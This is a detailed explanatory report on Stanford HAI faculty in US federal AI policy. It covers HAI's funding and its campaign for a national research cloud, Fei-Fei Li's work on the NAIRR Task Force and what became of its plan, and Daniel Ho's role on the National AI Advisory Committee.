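# Stanford HAI faculty on federal AI advisory bodies and at the US AI Safety Institute

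## Stanford HAI and the campaign for a national research cloud, 2019 to January 2021

Stanford University launched the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) in March 2019 for AI research, teaching and policy work. Its directors at launch were Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist behind the image dataset ImageNet, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost. Between 2021 and January 2025, three of HAI's leading figures took roles in the US government's work on AI. Li sat on the task force that planned a national computing service for AI researchers, the law professor Daniel Ho joined a committee that advises the President on AI, and the political theorist Rob Reich became senior advisor to the new US AI Safety Institute.

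HAI had been pressing its ideas on Washington, with some success, for more than a year before the first of these appointments, so it is hard to tell what the appointments added. Its first campaign was for a "National Research Cloud", HAI's name for a public service that would give academics government data and compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

### Who pays for HAI, and whom it teaches

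Most of HAI's money comes from gifts. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists $36.2 million in income for the year: $30.3 million in "gifts and other income", $4.6 million from endowments and $1.4 million in sponsored research. The report's gift figure combines all types of donors, so it doesn't show how much came from companies.

Corporate membership prices are public, though. Founding members pay $5 million a year for three years, according to Stanford HAI's brochure *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025), which includes endorsements from executives at Google, IBM and Wells Fargo. About $1.2 million of each year's fee goes into a "wallet" that the company can spend on projects with Stanford researchers. Stanford HAI's *Industry* lists cheaper tiers at $1 million, $350,000 and $75,000 a year.

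Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) credits the work of HAI's own policy staff to philanthropy, naming the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the donors Bob and Dottie King. By HAI's account, then, the policy team does not depend on company fees, but a brochure from Stanford HAI (2022) listed opportunities to engage with the team among the benefits of corporate membership.

The policy staff write briefs, answer federal agencies' requests for comment and arrange meetings, including meetings with 42 congressional offices and committees in the 2023–24 academic year. They also run a three-day Congressional Boot Camp on AI, which brings staffers from both parties to Stanford for sessions with its faculty. HAI counted 26 staffers at the first, in August 2022. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024), which uses the travel disclosures staffers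 must file, counted 24 that year, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. According to HAI, Stanford colleagues had founded an earlier congressional boot camp in 2014, five years before the institute existed.

HAI's boot camp began 19 months after Congress passed the law that HAI had campaigned for, so it could not have influenced the vote. Stanford HAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) records briefings to the offices of Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich and Representative Anna Eshoo, all sponsors of the research cloud bill, but these took place in the 2021–22 academic year, also after the law had passed. In 2019–20, early in the campaign, HAI spent $153,212 on policy programs and research dissemination, 2 percent of its total spending, according to Stanford HAI's *2020 Annual Report* (2021). Some staff pay may be recorded under other headings. Even so, the campaign was cheap, and it seems to have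 relied mostly on the directors' standing and contacts.

### The objection to company money

The usual objection to industry money in academic policy work is that a sponsor can gain without bribing professors or changing their findings. The sponsor picks which questions to fund, and scholars may go easy on a company they will have to approach again next year. A proposal that happens to suit the sponsor then reaches Congress under a university's name and looks like disinterested advice.

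HAI's cloud campaign fits this worry rather well. By 2020, HAI's founding corporate members included IBM and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS had also supplied $2 million in cloud credits, 11 percent of the institute's income that year. Steve Lohr explained in The New York Times' *Universities and Tech Giants Back National Cloud Computing Project* (2020) that the plan would make academics government-subsidized customers of the big technology companies. The government had previously built its own laboratories and supercomputing centers, but under this plan it would rent computing power, and some of the likely providers were HAI's funders.

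Etchemendy had answered the general charge in Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019), before the campaign went public. He wrote that HAI would seek money from federal grants, foundations, individuals, corporate philanthropy and corporate research grants so as not to depend on any one of them. He also wrote that HAI kept "complete intellectual and operational independence" and that no outsider set its research agenda or decided what it published. He argued that HAI should give a fair hearing to technology companies as well as their critics, because those companies would do most to determine AI's effect on people.

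Stanford University's standard gift letter also has the donor accept that the gift brings no "real or perceived influence" over research. But the Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019) described the university's affiliate programs as an exchange of membership fees for easier access to research programs, faculty and students. HAI now tells companies in its $1 million tier that they "help shape the problems that keep academic work grounded". That is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that outsiders have no part in the agenda, although helping to shape an agenda is less than setting it.

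Etchemendy's reply addresses control over findings, but not really the subtler problem of an institute and its sponsors wanting the same thing. This overlap does not prove that money led to the proposal. Universities had their own reasons for wanting cheap computing, and many researchers with no stake in HAI thought renting was the only affordable way to get it. Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Times that academics had to rely on the commercial cloud to keep up.

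### Committee seats and loaned posts

A professor who briefs a senator's staff stays outside the government. US law provides two common ways to become more involved in it, and they differ a good deal in what they let the professor do.

One is a part-time seat on an advisory committee. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, an agency that wants regular advice from a group including outsiders has to charter a committee, balance its membership, announce its meetings and, with some exceptions, open them to the public. The members keep their ordinary jobs and meet from time to time to agree on recommendations, which they publish. The officials who receive the advice are free to ignore it. Li and Ho held such seats.

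The other is a loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a university lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The university and the agency negotiate whether the agency covers all, part or none of the salary, so a professor can work full-time for the government while the university keeps paying. Federal conflict-of-interest rules apply throughout the loan. The professor works inside the agency, sees drafts that the public does not, and can help write what the agency publishes. Reich joined the AI Safety Institute on loan from Stanford.

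Influence is hard to trace under both arrangements. Committees publish minutes and reports, but an agency can ignore them. A loaned official may shape decisions directly, but the agency publishes the results under its own name and rarely identifies who wrote what.

### From a $120 billion plan to a request for a study

The research cloud began as part of one sentence in Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* (2019), published that October. The paper proposed it as a way to supply data and computing for research in the public interest. Li and Etchemendy asked the federal government to invest at least $120 billion in AI over ten years. Each year, $7 billion would go to research, $3 billion to education and $2 billion to entrepreneurs. By their account, the government had committed nearly $1 billion to AI research and development for 2020.

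HAI's large funding request was not unusual at the time. In November 2019 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, suggested creating a new science agency with $100 billion in funding, according to a report from a Washington conference by the Computing Community Consortium (2019), which represents computing researchers. A month later the think tank CNAS (2019) called for $25 billion a year in federal AI research. The research cloud was a more distinctive idea, and HAI soon campaigned for it separately.

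HAI organized the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a joint letter to the President and Congress. After the pandemic closed the campuses, Li and Etchemendy made the case themselves in a post on March 28, 2020, Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They explained that they were holding the letter back while university leaders dealt with the emergency.

However, William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute* that the university leaders had submitted the letter, and VentureBeat reported that they had sent it in 2019. The 2019 date is doubtful because Crumpler describes the letter as citing a Google chatbot that the company announced only in 2020. The text certainly became available, since Martin (2022) quoted from it in *Stanford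 University Asks Govt to Create Joint Research Cloud*. That article refers to "President Donald Trump", so 2022 is probably the date of a re-posting. The letter most likely circulated in some form, perhaps after March. Li and Etchemendy were in the best position to know that it had not been formally sent by then.

Their argument in the post rests on cost. Google had used nearly $1.5 million worth of computing to train that chatbot, Meena. Few companies could spend so much on a single project, and no ordinary university group could. Crumpler reported that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, a 300,000-fold increase. The usual pace of improvement in chips would have given a sevenfold increase. Cloud prices were falling, but demand grew so much faster that the lower prices hardly helped. If nothing changed, academics would leave for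 industry or give up on the most ambitious research, and a handful of companies would decide what to study. Etchemendy told Axios in *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) that someone at a college in a state like Kansas had no way to do this work.

This is a strong argument for public help but a weak guide to how much help to give. The Meena figure is the cost of one company's flagship project. It doesn't settle whether the government should enable every college to attempt something similar, pay for a few large academic projects, or spread smaller amounts widely. Discounted computing for thousands of researchers would not give each of them resources equal to Google's.

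Li and Etchemendy also wanted secure, privacy-protected access to records the government already held, such as those of Medicare and the Veterans Administration, along with weather data. The Washington Times (2020) misstated this, or at least stretched it, when it reported that the cloud would open technology companies' own data to outside academics.

In March 2020 the two directors asked for a task force drawn from government, universities and industry to work out how to establish the cloud. Li made the same request that year in a slide presentation, *The Need for a National Research Cloud for Human-Centered AI Research*, and left the future panel the difficult questions of how to keep research secure, how to protect privacy at a national scale, and whom to work with. This modest request was shrewd, because a study costs almost nothing and members of Congress could vote for it without settling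 who would run the cloud or pay for it.

### The bill and its backers

Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act in June 2020. Eshoo, a California Democrat whose district included Stanford, sponsored it in the House with Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio and Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey. MeriTalk reported that nine universities, including Stanford and Ohio State, endorsed the bill on June 30. More than 20 organizations backed the national research cloud the same day, including AWS, Google, IBM, Nvidia, and the nonprofits Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI.

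Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also supported the plan. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense, and Li's slides cite the commission's support as a point in the plan's favor. But Schmidt and another commissioner, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, sat on HAI's advisory council, and a third commissioner, Andy Jassy, ran AWS. Although the commission had its own reasons to want more AI research, mainly competition with China, its approval is weaker evidence of the plan's merits than approval from a group without these connections would have been.

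HAI has claimed more credit for this in some accounts than in others. Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud* says the institute "led efforts" throughout 2020 with the 22 universities and a bipartisan group of lawmakers. Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* more cautiously describes Li and Etchemendy as "one of the first" to have called for such a service, and Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource*, a later blueprint from Ho's lab, uses the same wording. Stanford HAI's *Support HAI*, addressed to prospective donors, gives the service as an example of the institute's "signature AI policy ideas".

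Outside reporting supports much of the bold version. The Times credited the concept to Li and Etchemendy and reported that academics took it to their political representatives and industry contacts. It dated the idea to March 2020, but the October 2019 plan shows that the idea is older. Crumpler also said that HAI led the university letter. Another clue is that Portman, one of the sponsors, talked of "a national research cloud" and of "democratizing access to computing power", and nearly the same phrases appear in Li's slides.

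None of these accounts shows what persuaded the sponsors, however. Portman and Heinrich had already founded the Senate's AI caucus, and the Trump administration was proposing to double federal spending on AI research by 2022 while cutting other science. Congress might well have done something for AI researchers without Stanford, but it seems less likely that it would have ordered a plan for this particular service.

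### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

The sponsors got their proposal into law through the defense bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. President Trump vetoed that year's bill over other matters. The House voted to override him on December 28, 2020, and the Senate followed on January 1, 2021. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law as one division of the defense act.

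The act created a National AI Initiative Office in the White House to coordinate federal AI work. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that later housed the AI Safety Institute, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Two of its provisions created the seats that Li and Ho would take.

One set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the official name for what HAI called the National Research Cloud. This provision was essentially the Portman–Heinrich–Eshoo bill. The other told the Secretary of Commerce to establish the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which would advise the President and the new office. NAIAC came from a broader bill that leaders of the House Science Committee had introduced in March 2020. Neither the 2019 plan nor the March 2020 post had proposed a standing committee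 of this kind, so HAI can reasonably claim some credit for the task force but hardly any for NAIAC.

The act authorized only a study of the cloud, with no computers and no money to buy computing time from others. The law reserved four of the task force's twelve seats for people from universities.

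## Fei-Fei Li on the National AI Research Resource Task Force, 2021 to 2023, and what came of its plan

Fei-Fei Li took one of those four university seats when the Biden administration announced the NAIRR Task Force on June 10, 2021. Congress had asked the panel to decide whether the NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to plan it. The members would not help run the NAIRR, and the panel was to disband within 90 days of submitting its report.

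### One member of twelve

The task force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. Two of the government members were co-chairs, one from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and one from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), lists three academics besides Li: Julia Lane of New York University, Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI held two of the private seats.

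HAI, Google and the Allen Institute had all backed the research cloud in 2020, so at least three of the task force's 12 members came from organizations already committed to the idea. The panel's finding that the cloud was feasible and advisable is therefore not very surprising, and its real choices were about the design.

The members held 11 public meetings and heard from 65 experts. They also asked for public comments twice, receiving 84 responses in 2021 and 24 in 2022. HAI responded both times, so Li's institute was advising a panel she sat on. The task force listed every respondent in its report, so HAI's involvement was public.

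Li's contribution is hard to identify because the task force presented its recommendations as collective, even where members disagreed. According to the White House's *Readout of the Sixth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2022), all 12 members met online that April, so Li was there. Members were still discussing which agency should host the service at their second-to-last meeting, according to the White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022). They chose NSF "by majority opinion", and the final report doesn't name the dissenters.

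The task force voted to approve the report on January 13, 2023. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* describes approval by "a majority", which could mean anywhere from seven to twelve votes, and doesn't include how Li voted. The best remaining way to assess HAI's influence is to compare what the institute wanted with what the task force recommended.

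### HAI's blueprint

HAI had published its own design for the resource in October 2021, when the task force had held only two or at most three meetings. The design, a Stanford RegLab blueprint, came out of a six-month project that HAI commissioned at Stanford Law School. Its principal authors were Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan.

The four disclosed their connections. Stanford had lobbied for the law that created the task force, and Wald, HAI's policy director, had built the coalition behind it and lobbied Congress in person. Li had given a guest lecture to the class. Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies supporting HAI with money and cloud computing. The four wrote that no donor or company was involved in researching or producing the paper, though they had asked many people for feedback. Those people included Eric Horvitz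 of Microsoft, whom they list among their lecturers and interviewees, and employees of IBM and OpenAI who attended a workshop in August 2021. Being asked for comments did not give these companies control over the paper, but their staff were able to give their views before it was published.

In 2022 HAI wrote that most of the task force's interim recommendations "aligned very closely" with this paper. The general scheme in the final report also aligned very closely with it. Both groups wanted to offer computing and data together, use a mix of commercial and public machines, and give researchers modest amounts of computing without a long application.

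However, Congress had already settled some of this in the 2020 law, which defined the NAIRR as computing resources "co-located" with government and other datasets. The law also gave the task force nine subjects to cover, including governance, security, privacy and barriers to the use of government data. Two competent groups working independently from that brief would probably have produced similar tables of contents. The details are a better test of influence, and they differ quite a lot between the two plans.

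### Where the two plans part

Ho and his colleagues wanted to start with the commercial cloud. The government would negotiate with existing vendors and subsidize researchers' use of their services, building on CloudBank, an NSF program that already gave academics access to four commercial clouds. Meanwhile, the government would fund a pilot of publicly owned machines to find out whether they could provide the same computing in the long run.

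The task force gave public machines a larger role from the beginning. Its first round of funding would expand computing at existing research sites, alongside discounted cloud contracts. The task force also wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

On who should run the service, Stanford RegLab's authors suggested that public machines could operate much as those at national laboratories or university supercomputing centers do. The NAIRR Task Force worked out a more elaborate arrangement:

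- Senior officials from several agencies would set the direction through a steering committee.
- NSF would house a small program office and pay for an "Operating Entity", a separate organization outside government.
- The Operating Entity would run the web portal, set the rules for access and support users.
- Universities, laboratories and companies would supply the computing and data, paid for by whichever agencies chose to take part.

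The two groups also disagreed about who should have access. The blueprint covered only academic and nonprofit research and proposed starting with faculty members and the students working with them. The task force added state, local and tribal agencies, and startups and small businesses that held certain federal grants. Ho's team would have given every eligible professor a basic allowance large enough for most projects. The task force's quick option was smaller, about $1,000 worth of computing, which is roughly enough for a one-semester class. Anyone who wanted more for a research project would have to go through peer review or a funding agency.

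Government data was half of HAI's original proposal, and the half in which the institute got the least of what it wanted. Its blueprint would have given subsidized computing to federal agencies that contributed valuable, previously unreleased data. The task force's plan let agencies qualify as users whether or not they contributed data, although their contributions could affect the size of their allocations.

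The task force divided the service into an open zone and a secure zone for legally protected material such as health records. Ho and his colleagues had likewise devoted a chapter to "virtual data safe rooms". But the task force left agencies' existing approval procedures in place, and it expected the first version to support only open data. Researchers would have had to wait for the Medicare and veterans' records that Li and Etchemendy had asked for in March 2020.

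The record shows a Stanford researcher advising the panel directly only on ethics review. Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, rather than Li, briefed members in April 2022 on how to review proposals for responsible AI research. Four other speakers, from Princeton, Northeastern, Indiana University and the consulting firm Deloitte, addressed the same subject. The panel later recommended an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people, who would help write the criteria for judging proposals and hear complaints. It also recommended mandatory yearly training for every user. The blueprint had a chapter on ethical safeguards too, but so many people advised the task force on ethics that the board can't sensibly be traced to a single source.

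"Very closely" overstates how well HAI's position matched the task force's. They agreed on the purpose of the service and its main components, but differed on how fast to rely on commercial vendors, whom to admit and how hard to push agencies for their data.

### Would it entrench the cloud companies?

Like HAI's original proposal, both plans would have made academics subsidized customers of the large cloud companies. Critics objected that this would strengthen the firms whose dominance the NAIRR was meant to offset. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, research groups that study the social effects of technology, made this argument in a joint response to the task force in 2021. The companies would gain revenue and a generation of users trained on their products, and researchers who might want to investigate the companies would come to depend on them.

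Stanford RegLab accepted that owning machines costs less than renting them when demand is close to continuous, and that the government knows how to build supercomputers. It still favored starting with vendors because AI researchers already used the commercial software and vendors could add capacity quickly. If the publicly owned pilot worked, the government could then move away from vendors.

The NAIRR Task Force proposed capping each supplier's award at $200 million, with at least six winners in each funding round and at least 18 suppliers in the finished service. These rules would have prevented one company from taking all the money, but a few could still have taken most of it, because three awards at the maximum would use $600 million of a $750 million round. The panel set no minimum share for public machines, so their share would depend on the bids. These proposals don't really answer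 the critics, and the panel was not well placed to reassure them because its members included a Google Cloud executive.

### The $2.6 billion estimate

The task force put the total cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would buy computing, data and other resources, in three rounds two years apart to keep the equipment up to date. The Operating Entity would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million.

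The members based these figures on one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021, which they adjusted upward because researchers had asked for more computing time than was available. This gave a little over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand users. They then allowed for growth in the number of AI researchers and added the cost of data, software and training.

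The 2020 campaign had left open whether the government should help many academics a little or a few of them a lot. The task force wanted to do both, which largely explains the plan's cost. In its first phase, the service would give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each on machines with four graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Or it could serve 25,000 people and also let up to 40 teams a year work on a problem the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Capacity would triple by about the end of the second year. GPT-3 was more than two years old when the report came out, so even the most ambitious academic projects would have trailed industry from the start.

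### The pilot

The task force asked Congress to authorize the NAIRR and appropriate money for it in 2023, and supplied a draft bill. President Biden acted first, calling for a pilot in his October 2023 executive order on AI, and NSF launched one in January 2024. The task force had suggested such a pilot as a stopgap that would run on existing resources until the full service was ready.

NSF ran it with 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, who donated computing, models and expertise, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners. The objection about the cloud companies still partly applied. The companies were no longer selling to the government, but academics relied on donations that the companies could withdraw, and were still learning to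 use the companies' products.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes practical projects, including one to train a model to recognize crop pests and diseases from more than 134 million captioned images and another at UC San Diego to automate radiation treatment planning for cervical cancer.

Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* that by September 2026 the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with AI resources. The task force had planned for 50,000 individual users in the opening phase alone. Even if each team had 20 people, the pilot would have reached only about 18,000.

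President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot was still operating. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended building a "lean and sustainable" operation to run the NAIRR. Trump's administration received few parts of Biden's AI policy as favorably. It probably helped that the idea had passed Congress during Trump's first term with sponsors from both parties.

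### A bill that keeps clearing committees

Although a president can start a pilot, making the NAIRR permanent in law requires an act of Congress. Senator Martin Heinrich, who had co-sponsored the task force bill, introduced the CREATE AI Act with three colleagues in July 2023 to do this. Committees in both chambers had approved it by September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but neither chamber passed it before that Congress ended.

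Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced a House version in March 2025. Heinrich's group followed in the Senate on April 29, 2026, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0, at the same session where it took up a bill on the former AI Safety Institute. In early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) still listed that vote as the last action and showed no House floor vote.

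Obernolte's argument was close to the one Li and Etchemendy had made in 2020. In Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he warned that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". His bill would cost much less than the task force's plan. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* explains that the money would come from donations by agencies and industry, with no new federal appropriations. That may be why the bill attracts so little opposition. Obernolte has also included the NAIRR in a broader and much more divisive draft law that would override many state AI laws, which could either help the NAIRR pass or cause it to fail.

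### The operations center goes to San Diego and Texas

In September 2026, without waiting for the bill to pass, NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center, which will build a national portal, train and support users, coordinate suppliers and take over suitable work from the pilot. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner, and Stanford has no part in the leadership.

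The center resembles the Operating Entity that the NAIRR Task Force had in mind, a body outside government working under an NSF program office, but its budget is far smaller. The award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, which is 11 to 13 percent of the $55 million to $65 million a year the task force had planned for operations. The task force estimated that the portal and user support alone would cost $25 million a year.

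Some of the gap comes from a difference in duties. NSF pays other teams to run parts of the pilot, and it ruled out using the award to buy or operate the computers that researchers use, or to run competitions for suppliers. The $35 million is also not comparable to the full $2.6 billion, most of which was for computing and other resources. The center's money comes from NSF's normal appropriations, a spokesperson told FedScoop, so Congress has not had to vote on it separately.

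The winners had their own ties to the task force. Stanzione, a member, runs the Texas center, and Norman, another member, was a professor at UC San Diego. Frank Würthwein, who now directs the operations center, had briefed the panel in August 2021 on how such a service might be owned and governed. These ties do not seem suspicious, given how few others could do the work. Both centers had run national research computing for decades, and NSF chose them through an open competition more than three years after the panel voted. HAI had argued for the service and supplied its name, but had never run anything similar.

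### Advice to the United Nations and California

Li has not held a federal seat since, but has advised the United Nations and the state of California. In August 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named Li to a new scientific advisory board. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill imposing safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and asked Li and other experts to help with an alternative. Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and set up a system for reporting serious incidents. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law with versions of all three.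 This advice became law faster than any in the NAIRR's history, but Li was one of three leaders, and the vetoed bill had already contained whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

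## Daniel Ho on the National AI Advisory Committee, from 2022

Daniel Ho joined the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in April 2022. The committee advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office on 13 subjects, from American competitiveness to legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law. Its remit is much wider than that of Fei-Fei Li's task force, which had one service to plan and a date by which to disband. NAIAC had no end date. The U.S. Code provision that established it, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, exempts it from the rule under which advisory committees expire unless the government renews them.

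### The first members

The Secretary of Commerce appoints NAIAC's members for three-year terms and can give them a second term. The department announced the first 27 members in April 2022. Twelve worked for companies, including James Manyika of Google, who became vice chair; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and executives from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and IBM. Seven were academics. The other eight came from nonprofits, a labor federation and a software trade group.

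Ho, an associate director of HAI, had co-written its 2021 blueprint for the research cloud. He had also co-written a 122-page report on federal agencies' use of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford's Daniel Ho Appointed as Advisor* (2022). While on NAIAC, he was also senior advisor on responsible AI at the Labor Department and a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, according to Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho*.

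Several of Ho's fellow members on NAIAC worked for HAI's corporate supporters. An archived NAIAC roster lists five working groups, and Ho co-chaired the one on rights, trust and safety with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Janet Haven, who ran Data & Society, a critic of the plans for the NAIRR.

### From draft to vote

A few members usually draft a recommendation, often after interviewing outside experts. The committee then discusses it in public, votes on it and publishes the text. Most published recommendations name the members who prepared them, so Ho's part is easier to identify than Li's was on the NAIRR Task Force.

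Congress also required a subcommittee on law enforcement, which has its own members and sends its drafts to the full committee. Ho was not on it, but another Stanford professor, the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt, was. NAIAC's *Field Testing of Law Enforcement AI Tools* (2024) began as a subcommittee draft in April. The subcommittee presented it to the full committee in May, according to FedScoop, and revised it in July. MeriTalk reported that the full committee approved it unanimously on September 4.

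FedScoop reported that the subcommittee put aside a proposal on reporting how often police use AI, then reworked it and brought it back. Minutes from NAIAC (2024) record six votes in favor that April, with three members absent.

### The study of agencies that missed their deadlines

Ho's best-known evidence on government AI came from outside NAIAC. In December 2022, eight months after his appointment, HAI and RegLab published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Ho checked whether federal agencies had met the requirements of the AI in Government Act and two executive orders from Trump's first term.

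Ho presented the results to the Senate's homeland security committee on May 16, 2023. In his testimony, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Ho, 2023), he told senators that 88 percent of agencies had failed to submit plans identifying their authority to regulate AI. Agencies had also been inconsistent about publishing inventories of the AI they used, and the government's personnel office was ten months late with a forecast of how many AI workers agencies would need. These figures show that White House orders often produced nothing the public could see, but they measure compliance with paperwork rather than how well agencies were using AI.

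Ho wanted Congress to strengthen the role of Chief AI Officers, senior officials responsible for AI within each agency. He credited this recommendation to NAIAC's first report, published that month. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required agencies to name such officers.

The timing suggests that Ho may have influenced the President's order. A Stanford study found a lack of leadership, a committee he sat on proposed a remedy, and the President ordered it five months later. But Ho had told the senators that they could copy the idea from the Evidence Act, an earlier law that made agencies appoint officials in charge of data and evaluation. White House staff could also have copied it from that law without reading the study or the committee's report. A draft of the order that changed after NAIAC reported would be much better evidence of influence, as would an account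 from one of the officials who wrote the order.

The order also achieved less than Ho had asked for. NAIAC's *Provide Authority and Resources to Promote Responsible Procurement Innovation for AI* (2024) reports that many agencies gave the new title to their existing chief information officers. It raises the concern that agencies were giving new duties to people who already had demanding jobs.

Ho used the research again in his December 2023 testimony to the House, citing a later version of the study and NAIAC's first report (Ho, 2023). He had told the Senate that he was speaking in a personal capacity. He therefore did not need a NAIAC seat to present the findings to Congress, though it probably made an invitation more likely.

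### How agencies buy AI

Ho's personal contribution to NAIAC's advice is clearest on government purchasing, which the committee addressed in *AI's Procurement Challenge* (October 2023). Federal agencies had spent an estimated $3.3 billion on AI contracts in 2022, about two and a half times as much as in 2017, under purchasing rules that dated from 1984. Many purchasing officials knew too little about AI to spot misleading sales claims. NAIAC suggested practices that the rules already allowed, such as splitting large purchases into smaller contracts and testing a product on the task the agency wanted it for.

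Seven months later NAIAC went further and proposed giving at least three civilian agencies "other transaction authority", the power to make agreements outside the standard purchasing rules. It had concluded that agencies rarely used the flexibility they already had. In return, each agency would have to run a procurement lab that tested new methods and shared the results. The Defense Department already had this authority, and one of its AI programs typically awarded prototype agreements within 30 to 60 days. With help from a lab at the Department of Homeland Security, the Food and Drug Administration had awarded a contract in 94 days, when such purchases usually took more than 180.

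These examples are successes chosen to support the proposal, and they are better evidence of speed than of whether the AI worked. NAIAC acknowledged that such agreements may not be subject to rules meant to protect taxpayers, which was one reason it proposed tying the new authority to a lab. It also wanted agencies to plan, before receiving the authority, how they would track their contracts.

Ho prepared the 2024 recommendation with Fred Oswald of Rice University and Trooper Sanders of Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit. They thanked Lawrence, the compliance study's lead author, and Lindsey Gailmard, another of Ho's co-authors, for helping to develop it. The content is also close to Ho's earlier work. In his May 2023 Senate testimony, he had already called for smaller, more flexible contracts, with the Defense Department as the model. He had also cited a 2021 paper he co-wrote on medical AI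 to warn that an algorithm that does well in one hospital can do much worse in the next. NAIAC made the same argument for testing products where agencies would use them.

Ho's ideas clearly reached NAIAC, but it is less clear whether they went any further. Congress decides which agencies get other transaction authority, so the White House could not have adopted the main proposal by memorandum.

NAIAC also drew on HAI's work without Ho's help. It took its $3.3 billion figure from HAI's annual AI Index and quoted Li's September 2023 Senate testimony, in which she argued that government purchasing could shape AI sooner than any new regulation. Manyika and Clark, two of Ho's fellow members, helped write that year's AI Index.

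### Police use of AI

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, acting for the President, told federal agencies to test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety, but did not require them to publish basic figures on how much they used it. NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) proposed that each law enforcement agency publish a yearly report giving the number of times it had used a high-risk AI tool, the purposes, the kinds of staff involved and the total cost. For facial recognition, the report would break down searches by type of crime and by the source of the image, such as a phone or a public camera.

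The figures would go into the same AI inventories that the Stanford study had found unreliable. In February 2024 NAIAC had also proposed narrowing two exceptions that let agencies omit systems from those inventories, one for sensitive police work and one for common commercial products (NIST, *NAIAC*, 2025). The link to Ho is weaker here than on purchasing, because the law enforcement subcommittee wrote the reporting proposal and Ho's committee only approved it. Anyone who had tried to use the inventories could also have noticed their gaps.

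The subcommittee's other main proposal, on field testing, addressed a problem that Ho had described in medicine. Police departments often have to rely on tests run by a tool's maker under controlled conditions. NAIAC wrote a checklist for testing a tool on real cases before adopting it. The police would first record their performance without the tool, then choose one of six kinds of test. The weakest compares one case with a similar one, and the strongest is a randomized trial in which officers don't know whether a recommendation came from the AI. Agencies would have to publish their plans and results even if they rejected the tool, which would make failures harder to hide.

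One of the checklist's examples, a study of the Miami police department's Real Time Crime Center, falls short of the checklist's top standard because the researchers did not assign cases to the center at random. Cases that used the center had 66 percent better odds of being solved than similar cases that did not. The researchers adjusted for neighborhood and type of crime, but some other difference between the cases could explain part of the gap. Miami's assistant police chief, Armando Aguilar, sat on the subcommittee.

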